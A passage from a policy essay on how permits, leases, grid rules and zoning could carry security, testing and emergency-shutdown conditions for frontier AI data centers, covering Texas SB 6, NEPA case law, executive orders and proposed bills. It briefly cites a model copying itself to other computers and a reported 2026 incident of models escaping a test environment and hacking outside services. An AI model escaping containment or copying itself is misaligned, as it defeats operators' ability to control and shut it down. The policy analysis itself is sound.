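Pipeline companies then challenged part of the rule, and in *GPA Midstream Association v. Department of Transportation* (2023) a federal appeals court struck it down for gathering lines, the pipes that collect gas and oil from wells. When the agency proposed the rule, it published no analysis of what covering these lines would cost or whether it was worthwhile. It gave its reasons only in the final rule, too late for anyone to comment. The rule remained in force for long-distance transmission lines, its main target. As in the Wyoming case on drilling exclusions, the agency lost because of how it had adopted the rule.

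Old pipelines remained the biggest omission, although covering them was feasible. After California passed its own valve law in 2011, PG&E installed automatic and remote valves on many of its existing lines, despite the expense and disruption to service. The federal approach would be worse for data centers than it was for pipelines because companies are building frontier compute facilities quickly. A shutdown rule that took eleven years and covered only new buildings would exempt most of the facilities that had worried people to begin with.

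### Cutting off data centers in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 6, which Governor Abbott signed in June 2025, is the closest existing law to an emergency-shutdown requirement. It grew out of the winter storm of February 2021, when the state ran short of power and the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), ordered blackouts that left millions of people in the cold.

The law, as the Texas Legislature passed it, imposes several duties. Not all of them are limited to users of 75 megawatts or more, though people often describe the law that way.

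| Provision | Who it covers | What can happen | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff equipment | Most new users on high-voltage lines, of any size, connected after 2025 | The utility cuts their power during forced blackouts | None specified |
| Backup power orders | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose own generators can serve half their demand | ERCOT, through the utility, makes them run the generators or use less | "Reasonable notice" |
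| Sites sharing a connection with an existing power plant | New sites above 75 MW | State regulators set conditions, so far a full cutoff | 30 minutes |
| Paid reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | They cut their use in return for payment | At least 24 hours |

The equipment duty comes closest to a physical off switch. Before a new user connects, the utility must have a protocol for cutting off that user's power, including any equipment needed to do so. Installing the equipment before connection avoids rebuilding a finished site. But the duty does not apply to sites connected before 2026, and the statute does not require anyone to test the equipment.

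The rules for sites that share a connection are the furthest along. A data center can connect faster by building beside an existing wind farm or gas plant and drawing power directly from it, but that takes power away from the grid. The state's Public Utility Commission therefore attaches conditions to each deal. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) lists two approvals by the end of May 2026, for a 265-megawatt data center beside a wind farm and a 760-megawatt one beside a gas plant.

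In both cases, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of ERCOT's instruction. ERCOT's control room first warns the site to get ready, then sends the instruction, and later tells the site it may resume. ERCOT described this sequence in June 2026 without mentioning any occasion when the control room had used it.

A third case, in July 2026, tested how firm the commission would be. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, was planning a 260-megawatt AI data center with Google beside the same 265.5-megawatt wind farm. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the dispute. The commission had already ordered the first data center there to be ready to shed up to 265.5 megawatts. ERCOT wanted the second to shed all of its load too, for a total of 525.5 megawatts, about twice what the wind farm can produce.

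The companies called this double-counting. The commission answered that if one data center switched off and the other stayed on, the second would use the wind power and none of it would reach the grid. ERCOT added that otherwise developers could pair an enormous data center with a tiny generator and leave most of the data center's load beyond anyone's control. The commission had the better argument, because the condition was meant to get the wind farm's power back, and shutting down only one data center might return none of it.

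According to Latitude Media, Crusoe also said that an AI data center could not respond within 30 minutes and that shutting down that fast would damage servers and lose data. The commission did not find these claims false, but it held that the grid's needs came first and that the damage was a commercial risk the developers had accepted in return for a quicker connection. It agreed that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning "when practicable." If Crusoe is right about its hardware, a ten-minute shutdown requirement would be expensive, and regulators would want to know the cost before writing one. They could learn more from a trial at a working data center than from the filings.

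While the case was under way, Crusoe transferred the data center to a separate company, Ensign, in a structure meant to keep the liabilities off Crusoe's balance sheet. The commission attached the conditions to the physical assets as well as to the owners, so they bind whoever buys the site next. This is the order's most reusable feature, because a security condition that bound only the original applicant could lapse if the site were sold.

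ERCOT can easily verify compliance because its meters show whether a site has stopped drawing power from the grid. But the Texas requirement is meant to protect the grid, so a data center may comply by switching to its own generators, and its AI models could then keep running. A shutdown requirement aimed at the AI would also have to cover backup power, and a meter at the grid connection would not be enough to check it.

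The trigger would also be harder to define. ERCOT can measure an approaching power shortage, and most engineers would agree on what the readings mean, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether an AI model is dangerous.

Grid rules could conflict with an AI shutdown. In July 2026 Texas also approved standards that require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, because losing several hundred megawatts of demand at once can destabilize the grid. An industry representative quoted in E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* put the cost at $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $150 million to $300 million for a 300-megawatt site. Industry groups dispute ERCOT's authority to impose the standards. Whoever writes a fast AI shutdown rule would need to agree with the grid operator on how quickly a large load may drop.

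Political support for the Texas rules has held so far, with some concessions. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reported in September that the commission had dropped a non-refundable fee from its general connection rules and given developers more time to start drawing power. Neither concession concerned the authority to cut a site off.

The state also has an unusually strong means of enforcement. When Governor Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the grid, he warned that projects could be denied access if they failed to disclose their owners, finances and water use (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). That threat is much more serious than New Jersey's fine against DataOne, though it weakens once a site is connected and running.

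Under Senate Bill 6, an overworked commission could lose the chance to impose shared-site conditions by missing a deadline. ERCOT has 120 days to study a proposed arrangement, and the commission then has 60 days to decide. If the commission is even one day late, the law treats the arrangement as approved without conditions, including any duty to shut down. By contrast, when the FDA misses a deadline, a drug still needs its approval.

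The other clause requires the commission to review any open-ended conditions at least every five years and decide whether to extend or rescind them. In the July case, the companies must apply for that review between three and five years after the order. The commissioners will then decide whether to keep a shutdown power that ERCOT may never have needed, when the data center is already running and has customers and employees.

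## The legal authority to put safety conditions on a data center

Texas regulators can order some data centers to cut their electricity use within 30 minutes because a state statute gives them power over sites that share a connection with a power plant. Every permit condition needs a similar basis in law. The law must let the agency set conditions, the condition must serve the law's purpose, and the company must need the permit. Most of the approvals a frontier compute facility goes through fail at least one of these tests when the condition concerns the theft of AI models or the danger they pose.

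### NEPA cannot supply the condition

In the 1980s a company wanted to build a ski resort at Sandy Butte, in a national forest in Washington State. State wildlife officials warned that the resort and the building it would attract could cut the local mule deer herd by as much as half. The Forest Service approved the resort anyway, and opponents sued, partly because the agency had no complete plan for reducing the harm.

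The Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). Justice Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer, as long as it had studied the loss first. He added that NEPA forbids "uninformed" decisions but lets agencies make unwise ones.

If a NEPA review found that a data center's guards would be easy to bribe, the agency would have no duty to require better guards. It could require them only if another law allowed it to, as the laws on national forests allow the Forest Service to put conditions in a ski resort's permit.

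The review might not cover guards at all, because NEPA concerns effects on the physical environment. Courts have disagreed about whether those include the effects of sabotage. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not simply refuse to consider a terrorist attack on stored fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In 2009 the Third Circuit declined to require the same study for a plant in New Jersey. Even the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would not help much with the theft of model weights, because it concerned radiation escaping from the site, and copying weights causes no pollution.

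*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) gives agencies even more room to leave such questions out. The case concerned an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of northeastern Utah. The federal board that approved the railway wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court faulted the board for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, 8 to 0. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate, and that courts must defer to the agency's reasonable choices about where the study stops. If the Bureau of Land Management were reviewing only the Nevada company's six miles of power line, it could decline to study what the data center would do with the electricity.

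Deference does not extend to an agency's view of its own powers. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute allows. An agency can study less with little legal risk, but if it attaches an unfamiliar kind of condition to a permit, it must persuade a judge that Congress authorized the condition. I see no reason to expect judges to read laws that Congress wrote for rivers and rangeland broadly enough to allow AI security conditions.

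### Two orders, six months apart

The government has more freedom to set conditions when it owns the land. President Biden relied on that freedom in Executive Order 14141, signed on January 14, 2025. The order required the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites that they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centers, meaning ones able to develop models at or beyond the state of the art.

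Each applicant had to submit a plan for securing its work, including rules on who and what could enter the site. A company that won a lease would have taken on further duties:

- It had to follow technical standards for cybersecurity, supply chains and physical security, which the Commerce Department would identify. The standards would cover everything at the site, including model weights.
- It had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then the government's model-testing body, for joint research and evaluations. These would assess national security and other significant risks from models that the company developed, ran or stored there.
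- It had to report who was financing the project.

These terms were stronger on security than on testing. A lessee that ignored the security standards would have broken its lease. For testing, it would only have had to cooperate with evaluators, and an alarming result would not by itself have kept a model out of service. The order had no emergency-shutdown requirement.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, in Executive Order 14318. By then the Energy Department had named 16 possible sites and asked developers for information, but no company had signed a lease on Biden's terms. A signed lease would have been harder to undo, because revoking the order would not have changed the terms of the lease.

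The new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers private as well as federal land. It defines a data center project as one that requires more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI work, which is much easier to measure than whether a building could train a state-of-the-art model.

| | Order 14141 (January 2025) | Order 14318 (July 2025) |
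|---|---|---|
| Main benefit to developers | Leases of federal land | Faster permits, financial support and federal land |
| Security | Federal standards, covering model weights | No duty on developers; military leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations" |
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Emergency shutdown | None | None |
| Electricity | Lessees had to match their demand with new clean power | Gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment qualifies for the same help |

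"Force protection" is the military's term for keeping its people and bases safe. A base commander could use the force protection clause to demand fences and background checks, but it does not mention AI models.

Order 14318 gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that could help these projects and directed the Council on Environmental Quality to work with them on new ones. The director of the council that runs FAST-41 can post a project on the Permitting Dashboard and then move it into full coverage. The order also directs the Commerce Department to offer support such as loans, grants and tax incentives. If federal money pays for less than half of a project, agencies presume they don't have enough control over it for NEPA to apply to the funding.

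The order gave up most of the government's bargaining power. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, if it protects national security, or if one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. A secretary could refuse to designate a project whose sponsor has poor security, but almost any frontier compute facility would qualify on size alone.

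Still, the revocation removed an instruction without changing the underlying powers. Order 14318 states that it does not impair the authority the law gives departments. The Energy Department could put the Biden security terms into its next lease without approval from Congress.

Soon after the order, the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2025 the Air Force offered about 3,100 acres at five bases for long-term leases. Federal law requires the military to charge at least fair market value. The military must also keep the right to revoke a lease at any time, unless it finds that giving up that right serves national defense or the public interest. Lenders will not like financing a multibillion-dollar building on land that the landlord can take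 back, so developers have a strong reason to ask the military to give up the right. The government could ask for a security requirement in return.

### What the December 2026 Act changes

The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House passed the same text on December 1, according to Joule Post. Many published analyses describe the September bill, which differed from the final law on several relevant points. The contents list in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) includes clean water, nuclear licensing and electric transmission, but none of its titles concerns AI security, model testing or emergency shutdown.

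The Act makes a NEPA review less likely. According to the ENR and EPW Democrats, the November changes excluded from review federally funded broadband projects in rights-of-way that an agency had already analyzed. Transportation Department money triggers a review only if the federal share reaches $10 million. The Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, on the day the president signed the Act. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, reports that, except for large transportation projects, the bill would limit review of federally funded projects to those over which an agency has "predominant control and responsibility."

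According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill as introduced would also bind other agencies to the lead agency's decision about what level of review a project needs. If the Bureau of Land Management decided that a data center's power line needed no study, an agency that knew more about espionage could not insist on one.

In a November memo on the substitute text, Bookbinder (2026) objects to a provision under which agencies need not consider any study that appears after they announce the review. If a project's impact statement takes two years, the review could leave out two years of findings about what AI models can do. Agencies may still consider that research, but people who want them to would have no way to require it.

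Deadlines and the 150-day limit on lawsuits weaken outsiders further. Joule Post reports that challenges now go straight to the federal appeals court for the project's region, and that a judge can no longer halt a project early based on a NEPA claim alone. Neighbors who thought a security review was a sham could at best get a better review document while the data center kept operating.

The Act leaves conditions set under other laws mostly unchanged. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter conclude that, with some exceptions, it does not significantly alter what courts can do under the statutes that govern the permits. C2ES Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Act, commissioned their memo and sent it to Congress. The shorter deadline for NEPA lawsuits does not repeal a security requirement lawfully included in a lease.

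The Act's data center provisions concern money. They direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) cites an estimate from Senator Martin Heinrich's office that data centers could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. Utilities would also have to report their sales to data centers separately. Those reports could help a security regulator find the largest facilities, whereas the Department of Homeland Security was unable to find the fertilizer warehouse in West, Texas.

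S. 5848 would narrow the duty to pay by exempting data centers that mainly provide internet access, telecommunications or similar services. The House is likely to vote on it on December 8. Earthjustice, in an analysis that Johnson quotes, thinks the exemption could cover cloud providers and companies that run AI models for customers, though it calls the effect uncertain. A safety law that used the same definition of a data center could miss many of the sites it was meant to regulate.

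### Can an agency add a condition later?

Title IV of the Act, which its sponsors call "Project Certainty," limits when a federal agency can withdraw or change a permit. Its main purpose was to stop presidents from blocking projects they dislike, as President Trump had done to offshore wind farms, but it also protects data centers.

The protection begins once a project holds every federal permit that it needs to build or operate, according to Alaska News' *Senate permitting bill would limit when agencies can pull a project's permits* (2026). It also covers permits that were already in effect. After that, an agency may revoke, suspend or materially change a permit only for a listed reason:

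- a court order
- fraud, or a material violation of the permit or the law
- the permit holder's request
- new information showing that the project poses an urgent and specific danger, whether to national security, the environment, people or property
- action under "any applicable law or regulation"

If the company sues, the agency has to prove that one of these reasons applied. A judge who disagrees can restore the permit and make the government pay legal fees and the costs of delay. If the agency acted in bad faith, the government could also owe 25 to 50 percent of what the company had spent on development and construction. If the company had spent $8 billion, that would be $2 billion to $4 billion.

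The September bill was harsher, requiring the 25 to 50 percent payment without any finding of bad faith and making no exception for other laws. Heatmap News' *Why Project Certainty Is the Thorniest Part of the Permitting Bill* (2026) listed among the bill's clear oversights that it would have let fully permitted projects escape future regulations.

Supporters think the final text fixed this. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a sponsor, called the exception for other laws "intentionally broad" and said agencies could still apply new pollution rules to existing permits. The Arnold & Porter lawyers agree, and add that routine enforcement, such as inspecting a site, does not change a permit.

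Ten days before the Senate vote, Bookbinder wrote that the substitute still "effectively immunizes any project with a federal permit from changes in any federal law." On this view, the exceptions matter less than the danger of misreading them, because no official will risk billions of dollars on how a judge interprets them.

The supporters' reading fits the section's wording better, but the wording can't be as broad as it seems. Every lawful agency action is authorized by some law, so if any law were enough, the president could cancel a wind farm under the general statutes on public land, and the section would accomplish nothing. A judge will probably look for a narrower meaning, most likely one that separates rules that apply to everyone from actions aimed at a single project. The Arnold & Porter memo's reference to "generally applicable laws and regulations" suggests the same distinction.

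Under that reading, whether an AI safety condition binds an existing data center would depend heavily on how the government imposes it. Suppose the whole Nevada campus is on public land and has all its permits, and in 2029 the government learns that spies have been recruiting data center technicians. A new security duty would probably bind the campus if Congress passed a law on the security of frontier compute facilities, or if an agency used a statute to adopt a rule for all of them after public comment. If the Bureau of Land Management instead rewrote only this company's permit, it would probably need to show an urgent and specific threat at this site. An internal memo to field offices would be an even weaker legal basis, as the Wyoming drilling case suggests.

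The exceptions don't cover gradual change well. A company might get its permits while running models that help with office work, and five years later run one that could design a pathogen. The company would have violated nothing, and there would be no single day on which an urgent new threat appeared.

Agencies can avoid much of this trouble by providing for later changes in the original permit. A condition could require the operator to meet the current federal security standard, as updated every two years, so that the agency could enforce each update without amending the permit. This matters most for a shutdown duty, because Title IV protects a project's operation "at normal capacity," and an order to turn off the computers would interfere with that. If the original permit allows such an order, the operator has agreed to it. Otherwise the agency would have to fit the order into an exception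 during the emergency.

The Act makes the first version of a permit more important, because later changes are risky, but its deadlines leave less time to get that version right.

Corrected reviews may not help either. In an earlier memo on the September bill, Bookbinder (2026) argued that if a court sent back a flawed NEPA review, Title IV would presumably stop the agency from changing the permit to reflect what it then learned. Under the final text, the agency would again need an exception, and a court order to redo the review is not clearly an order to change the permit.

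Some projects might gain protection without ever having a permit. Jaramillo (2026), in *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent*, points out that the September bill also protected an agency's finding that a project needed no further permits. Matthew Littleton, a former Justice Department lawyer, worried that if the EPA sent companies letters saying their portable gas turbines needed no permit, a later administration might be unable to reverse them. The Arnold & Porter lawyers read the Senate's definition as covering only final decisions, which would exclude casual advice from staff but perhaps not a formal letter. For security, this means an agency should be careful about telling a developer in writing that no approval is necessary.

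### What each approval can carry

Title IV restrains federal agencies, and states and counties issue their own permits. The table gives a rough judgment of how likely each approval is to support each kind of condition under existing law.

| Approval | Security | Model testing | Emergency shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease of federal land | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Federal loan or grant | Fairly strong, if the funding law allows it | Fairly strong, if the funding law allows it | Fairly strong, if the funding law allows it |
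| Right-of-way for a power line to private land | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Air or wetlands permit | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Grid connection | Only to protect the grid | Very weak | Strong, but for the grid's needs |
| New state licensing law | Strong, unless federal law overrides it | Less certain | Strong, unless federal law overrides it |
| County zoning approval | Physical security only | Very weak | Possible through building codes |

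A landlord can ask for things that a regulator cannot, so in principle a lease is the best way to set safety conditions. But developers don't have to lease, and if the security terms cost more than the land is worth, they will buy land elsewhere.

A right-of-way gives the government less authority. Federal land law lets the Bureau of Land Management set terms that protect lives, property and the public interest in the land that a power line crosses. The Bureau could argue that a stolen AI model endangers lives, but the model would be in a private building miles from that land. A judge deciding the question without deferring to the Bureau would probably conclude that Congress had dangers like wildfires and falling towers in mind.

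Federal funding might be a more effective way to put safety conditions on data centers on private land. Suppose the Commerce Department lent $1 billion toward an $8 billion campus. Because it would be covering only 12.5 percent of the cost, the department would presume under Order 14318 that the loan needed no environmental review under NEPA. The loan agreement could still require the campus to let a government team try to break in every year, if the law creating the loan program allowed such terms.

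Conditions in an air permit have to concern air pollution. The Army Corps of Engineers weighs the public interest broadly when it reviews an individual wetlands permit, but its regulations require conditions to relate directly to the project's impacts and be reasonably enforceable. Developers who qualify for a general permit do not go through that review.

States have a narrower version of the same power when they decide whether to certify that a federally permitted project will meet water quality standards. The Act limited this power further, and Joule Post reports that a state now needs clear and convincing evidence to refuse a certification. Even under the old rules, a state could not have used the certification to require background checks on server technicians.

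### Connecting to the grid

Developers of almost every large data center eventually want a grid connection, so the approval for that connection applies to projects on private land, unlike a federal lease. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, while state commissions generally regulate service to customers. Both can require equipment that keeps the system stable. Texas Senate Bill 6 goes further than most such rules.

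Here too, the law's purpose limits the conditions FERC can set. FERC must keep rates and terms just and reasonable, without undue discrimination between customers. Under a 2005 law, it also approves mandatory reliability standards, which include cybersecurity rules. Those rules protect the grid from hackers, but a data center's AI models are not part of the grid.

A regulator could defend an order to cut 300 megawatts during a supply shortage much more easily than one issued because a model had begun copying itself to other computers. In the second case, a company could argue that the regulator had used its authority over electricity to regulate software. To prevent that argument, a legislature would only have to add a second legal reason for the cut, since the same switch would be used in both cases.

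Developers can also postpone the grid connection. A campus with its own gas plant, like the one in Abilene, may run for some time without drawing all its power from the grid.

### States, counties and the limits on exactions

State legislatures have general power to protect health and safety. They could require a license for any data center above a certain size, as they do for hospitals, even if the project needs no federal permit. Several states have used that power to regulate the companies that develop frontier models.

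The main threat to a state license is a federal law that overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would displace many state AI laws. The order said the proposal should leave alone state laws on AI computing and data center infrastructure, except for generally applicable permitting reforms. Under that plan, a state license for the building would be safer than a state rule about the models inside it. A state requirement to test every model before it runs in the building would be near the line between the two.

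Through zoning, counties and cities have the most direct control over whether a data center gets built, but they have the least authority over AI. They often approve large projects through conditional permits, which attach terms on noise, traffic or water. The Constitution limits terms called exactions, in which the government asks the owner to give up land or money in return for the permit.

The rule that a permit condition must have an "essential nexus" with the harm a project causes comes from *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987). A family wanted to replace a small beach bungalow with a larger house. The Commission would permit this only if they let the public walk across their beach, arguing that the house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Supreme Court saw no connection between blocking a view from the road and letting people already on the beach walk along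 it.

*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) added a limit on how much a government can demand in exchange for a permit. An Oregon city told the owner of a plumbing store to give up about a tenth of her land, partly for a bicycle path, before she could expand. The Court held that the city had to show "rough proportionality" between its demand and the effects of that particular project. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a California man had paid a traffic fee of more than $23,000 to put a manufactured home on his land. The Court held unanimously that these limits can apply even when a legislature sets the fee for everyone. It left open whether such a fee must fit each property as closely as *Dolan* requires for a condition on a single project.

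If a county needs a $12 million fire station and its engineers show that a data center accounts for a quarter of the new demand, the county can easily defend requiring a $3 million contribution. Requiring the full $12 million would probably fail the proportionality test. Requiring a $3 million payment to a laboratory that tests AI models for bioweapons risk would fail the nexus test, because the payment is unrelated to the building's effect on the county.

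Most security requirements are not exactions, because they tell the owner how to run the property without taking any of it. One example is a rule that two people must be present whenever someone opens a server cage. Such a rule must still satisfy ordinary zoning law, which in most states requires a connection to local land use and welfare. The county could point to diesel tanks and batteries that an intruder might set on fire, but it would struggle to explain why the theft of a model by someone overseas is a zoning matter.

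Requiring inspections is legally harder because it means letting officials onto private property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their land. But the Court said that governments may generally make health and safety inspections a condition of a permit if the inspection has the connection that *Nollan* and *Dolan* require. Annual visits to check a shutdown system should meet that test, but a permanent government office inside the data center with unlimited access to its models would be harder to justify.

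Local governments already have some experience with shutdown equipment through their building codes. The National Electrical Code, which most places adopt in some form, has an article that relaxes some wiring rules for computer rooms if they have a control that disconnects the power, so that firefighters can work safely. Many designers follow the ordinary wiring rules instead, partly because someone could accidentally use the control and shut down the whole room. Many operators would probably avoid an AI shutdown requirement too if they could do so by choosing a different section of the code.

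A county that wants safety conditions it can't impose through zoning can ask for them in exchange for a tax abatement. Developers often request abatements, and no county has to grant one. The agreement could require yearly shutdown drills, for example, even if the county had no power to order them through a zoning permit. A developer who found the drills too expensive could turn down the abatement and still build.

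## The proposals for AI data centers, tested against the record

A county can get a yearly shutdown drill in return for a tax abatement, and the federal government could get much more in return for land, loans or a quick decision. People disagree about whether it should. Some would put safety requirements on the building, and others on the company that trains the AI model. Others would stop construction until Congress passes safeguards, and some would add no conditions.

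### Speed in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones*, written in early 2025, proposes that the government choose regions where companies could quickly build computer clusters drawing at least five gigawatts, about 17 times as much as the hypothetical Nevada site. The government would speed up the companies' permits and help finance their power plants. In return, the companies would have to protect their models against the best state-backed hackers.

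The case for the trade is that the market doesn't provide enough security. An AI company that slows down to secure its models loses ground to rivals that don't, and much of the harm from a theft falls on others. Companies might spend more on security if doing so got them electricity a year sooner.

The paper's figures suggest the offer could be worth a lot. The Institute puts the cost of a data center built around Nvidia's H100, an older AI chip, at about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity costs only about $550 a year per chip. If the Nevada site held 200,000 of these chips, each month they sat idle waiting for power would waste nearly $190 million. The real loss would be smaller, because the company could buy the chips later or install them elsewhere, but saving two months could still pay for many guards and engineers.

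As precedents, the Institute cites federal grid grants that required cybersecurity plans and American chip factory subsidies that the Commerce Department can take back if a recipient breaks the terms. Losing a large subsidy would hurt much more than New Jersey's fine hurt DataOne. The paper is among the most direct discussions of permits as a tool for AI security, but it argues for the idea without testing it, and it does not report whether the conditions on these grants and subsidies made anyone more secure.

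Developers can already get faster permits under Order 14318 without agreeing to security measures in return. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* describes stricter expectations attached to federal help in 2026 and a move toward mandatory reporting of energy use. Officials could attach security conditions in the same way, but they have used conditions to address electricity costs, not model theft.

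Speeding up the review could also weaken the security terms. The Institute suggests emergency procedures for environmental review, but the emergency review at Velvet-Wood left the groundwater tests for later. The Institute also suggests limiting public access to reviews of classified projects. Guard schedules should stay secret, but if outsiders can't read a security condition, they won't notice when the operator stops meeting it. The Institute's proposed exclusions are easier to defend because they would cover federal loans for design work and early purchases of parts, which disturb no ground.

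### Duties on the company that trains the model

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models wherever their computers are. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires similar frameworks, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits in 2028, which no other state has required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

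Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes required risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's draft law from June 2026 also included a duty to protect model weights and training infrastructure, with penalties tied to worldwide revenue.

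Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what the model is doing, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. A building permit covers none of this. Amodei's comparison in June of AI with cars, airplanes and medicines supports this position. The FAA approved the design of the 737 MAX, and nobody would expect the county that issued the building permit for Boeing's factory to have caught the flaw in MCAS, the plane's flight-control software.

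The same case shows how developer rules can fail. State frameworks resemble the security plans that chemical companies wrote for themselves and, as inspectors found on return visits, often did not fully follow. Illinois's audits would serve the same purpose as those visits. Embedded evaluators address a different failure. At Boeing, concerns about MCAS stayed inside the company. An evaluator who reported to someone outside it might have passed them on. Whether evaluators would do so depends on who pays them, who can remove them, and whether the company tells them when a design changes.

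The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would put the shutdown duty on the developer too. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these after a serious incident, and a company that disobeyed would owe up to $20 million a day. Lieu argues that officials need options between doing nothing and a shutdown with global effects, so the bill also asks the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model down.

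The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "structured testing." In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Homeland Security could argue that the hacking took place outside the test, but if OpenAI successfully argued that the whole episode was a test, the department might have no power over it.

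### Waiting until safeguards exist

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez followed with a House version in June. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that require government approval of AI products before their release and ensure that workers share in the gains. Those laws would also have to prevent new sites from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and give communities a veto. The ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with dense or liquid-cooled equipment. The Nevada project exceeds that threshold 15 times over.

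*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Ocasio-Cortez blaming the harm to communities on the absence of federal law. The history of permitting gives another reason to pause construction, because new rules tend to exempt what companies have already built, as the federal valve rule did. A ban would keep the number of exempt sites from growing while Congress debated the rules.

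The ban's effect on safety would be narrower than its name implies. The laws needed to lift it would not have to address stolen model weights or emergency shutdown, and companies could keep training models on the computers they already have. Unlike the chemical security program, which ended because Congress did not act, the ban would continue until Congress passed those laws. That would give AI companies a strong reason to support legislation, but the required laws reach so far into jobs, climate and union policy that Congress might never pass them all. *Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduce federal AI data center moratorium bill* counted similar proposals in at least 12 states by March. Texas tried a milder version in the fall by pausing permits, but the pause ended within weeks.

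Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the claim about careful companies more than he argues for it. The permitting record can show whether a safeguard works as written, but it can't settle this dispute because it can't show whether any safeguard would be enough for a model nobody has built yet.

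### Building without new conditions

C3 News Magazine, a conservative energy publication, borrows the idea of special compute zones but says that other priorities on Energy Department land should be "subsidiary to speed-to-power." It suggests paying developers for reaching milestones, from a first 5 megawatts to several gigawatts within five to ten years. Outside conservative circles, Anthropic has also complained of "yearslong delays" in building data centers and power plants, so a company can want both strict rules for AI developers and quick permits for construction.

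Some in the industry would rely on safety standards that companies write together. In *AI policy window*, OpenAI promises a voluntary effort with other leading developers "with or without government support." The company does not oppose government rules in the paper and has supported some elsewhere, but its plan would not depend on them.

The best evidence for adding no safety conditions is that speed by itself has done less damage than critics expected. The drugs reviewed fastest had fewer safety problems afterward, and excluded oil wells usually got much the same fieldwork as before. Each new condition also gives an agency another reason to be late. But companies have a poor record of adopting safety measures voluntarily when the measures cost money and the danger is rare, as the missing valves at San Bruno showed. Paying only for milestones would make matters worse, because developers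 would have the same reason to rush the last steps that FDA reviewers had before a deadline.

### What each requirement would ask of a site

People who call for "security" at data centers may mean anything from locked doors to a bunker. RAND, a research organization that has long advised the US government, defined five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, based on the kind of attacker a site could probably stop.

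| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The report also lists 38 distinct ways to steal a model, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An inspector could therefore test a site against specific attacks instead of judging whether its plan seems reasonable.

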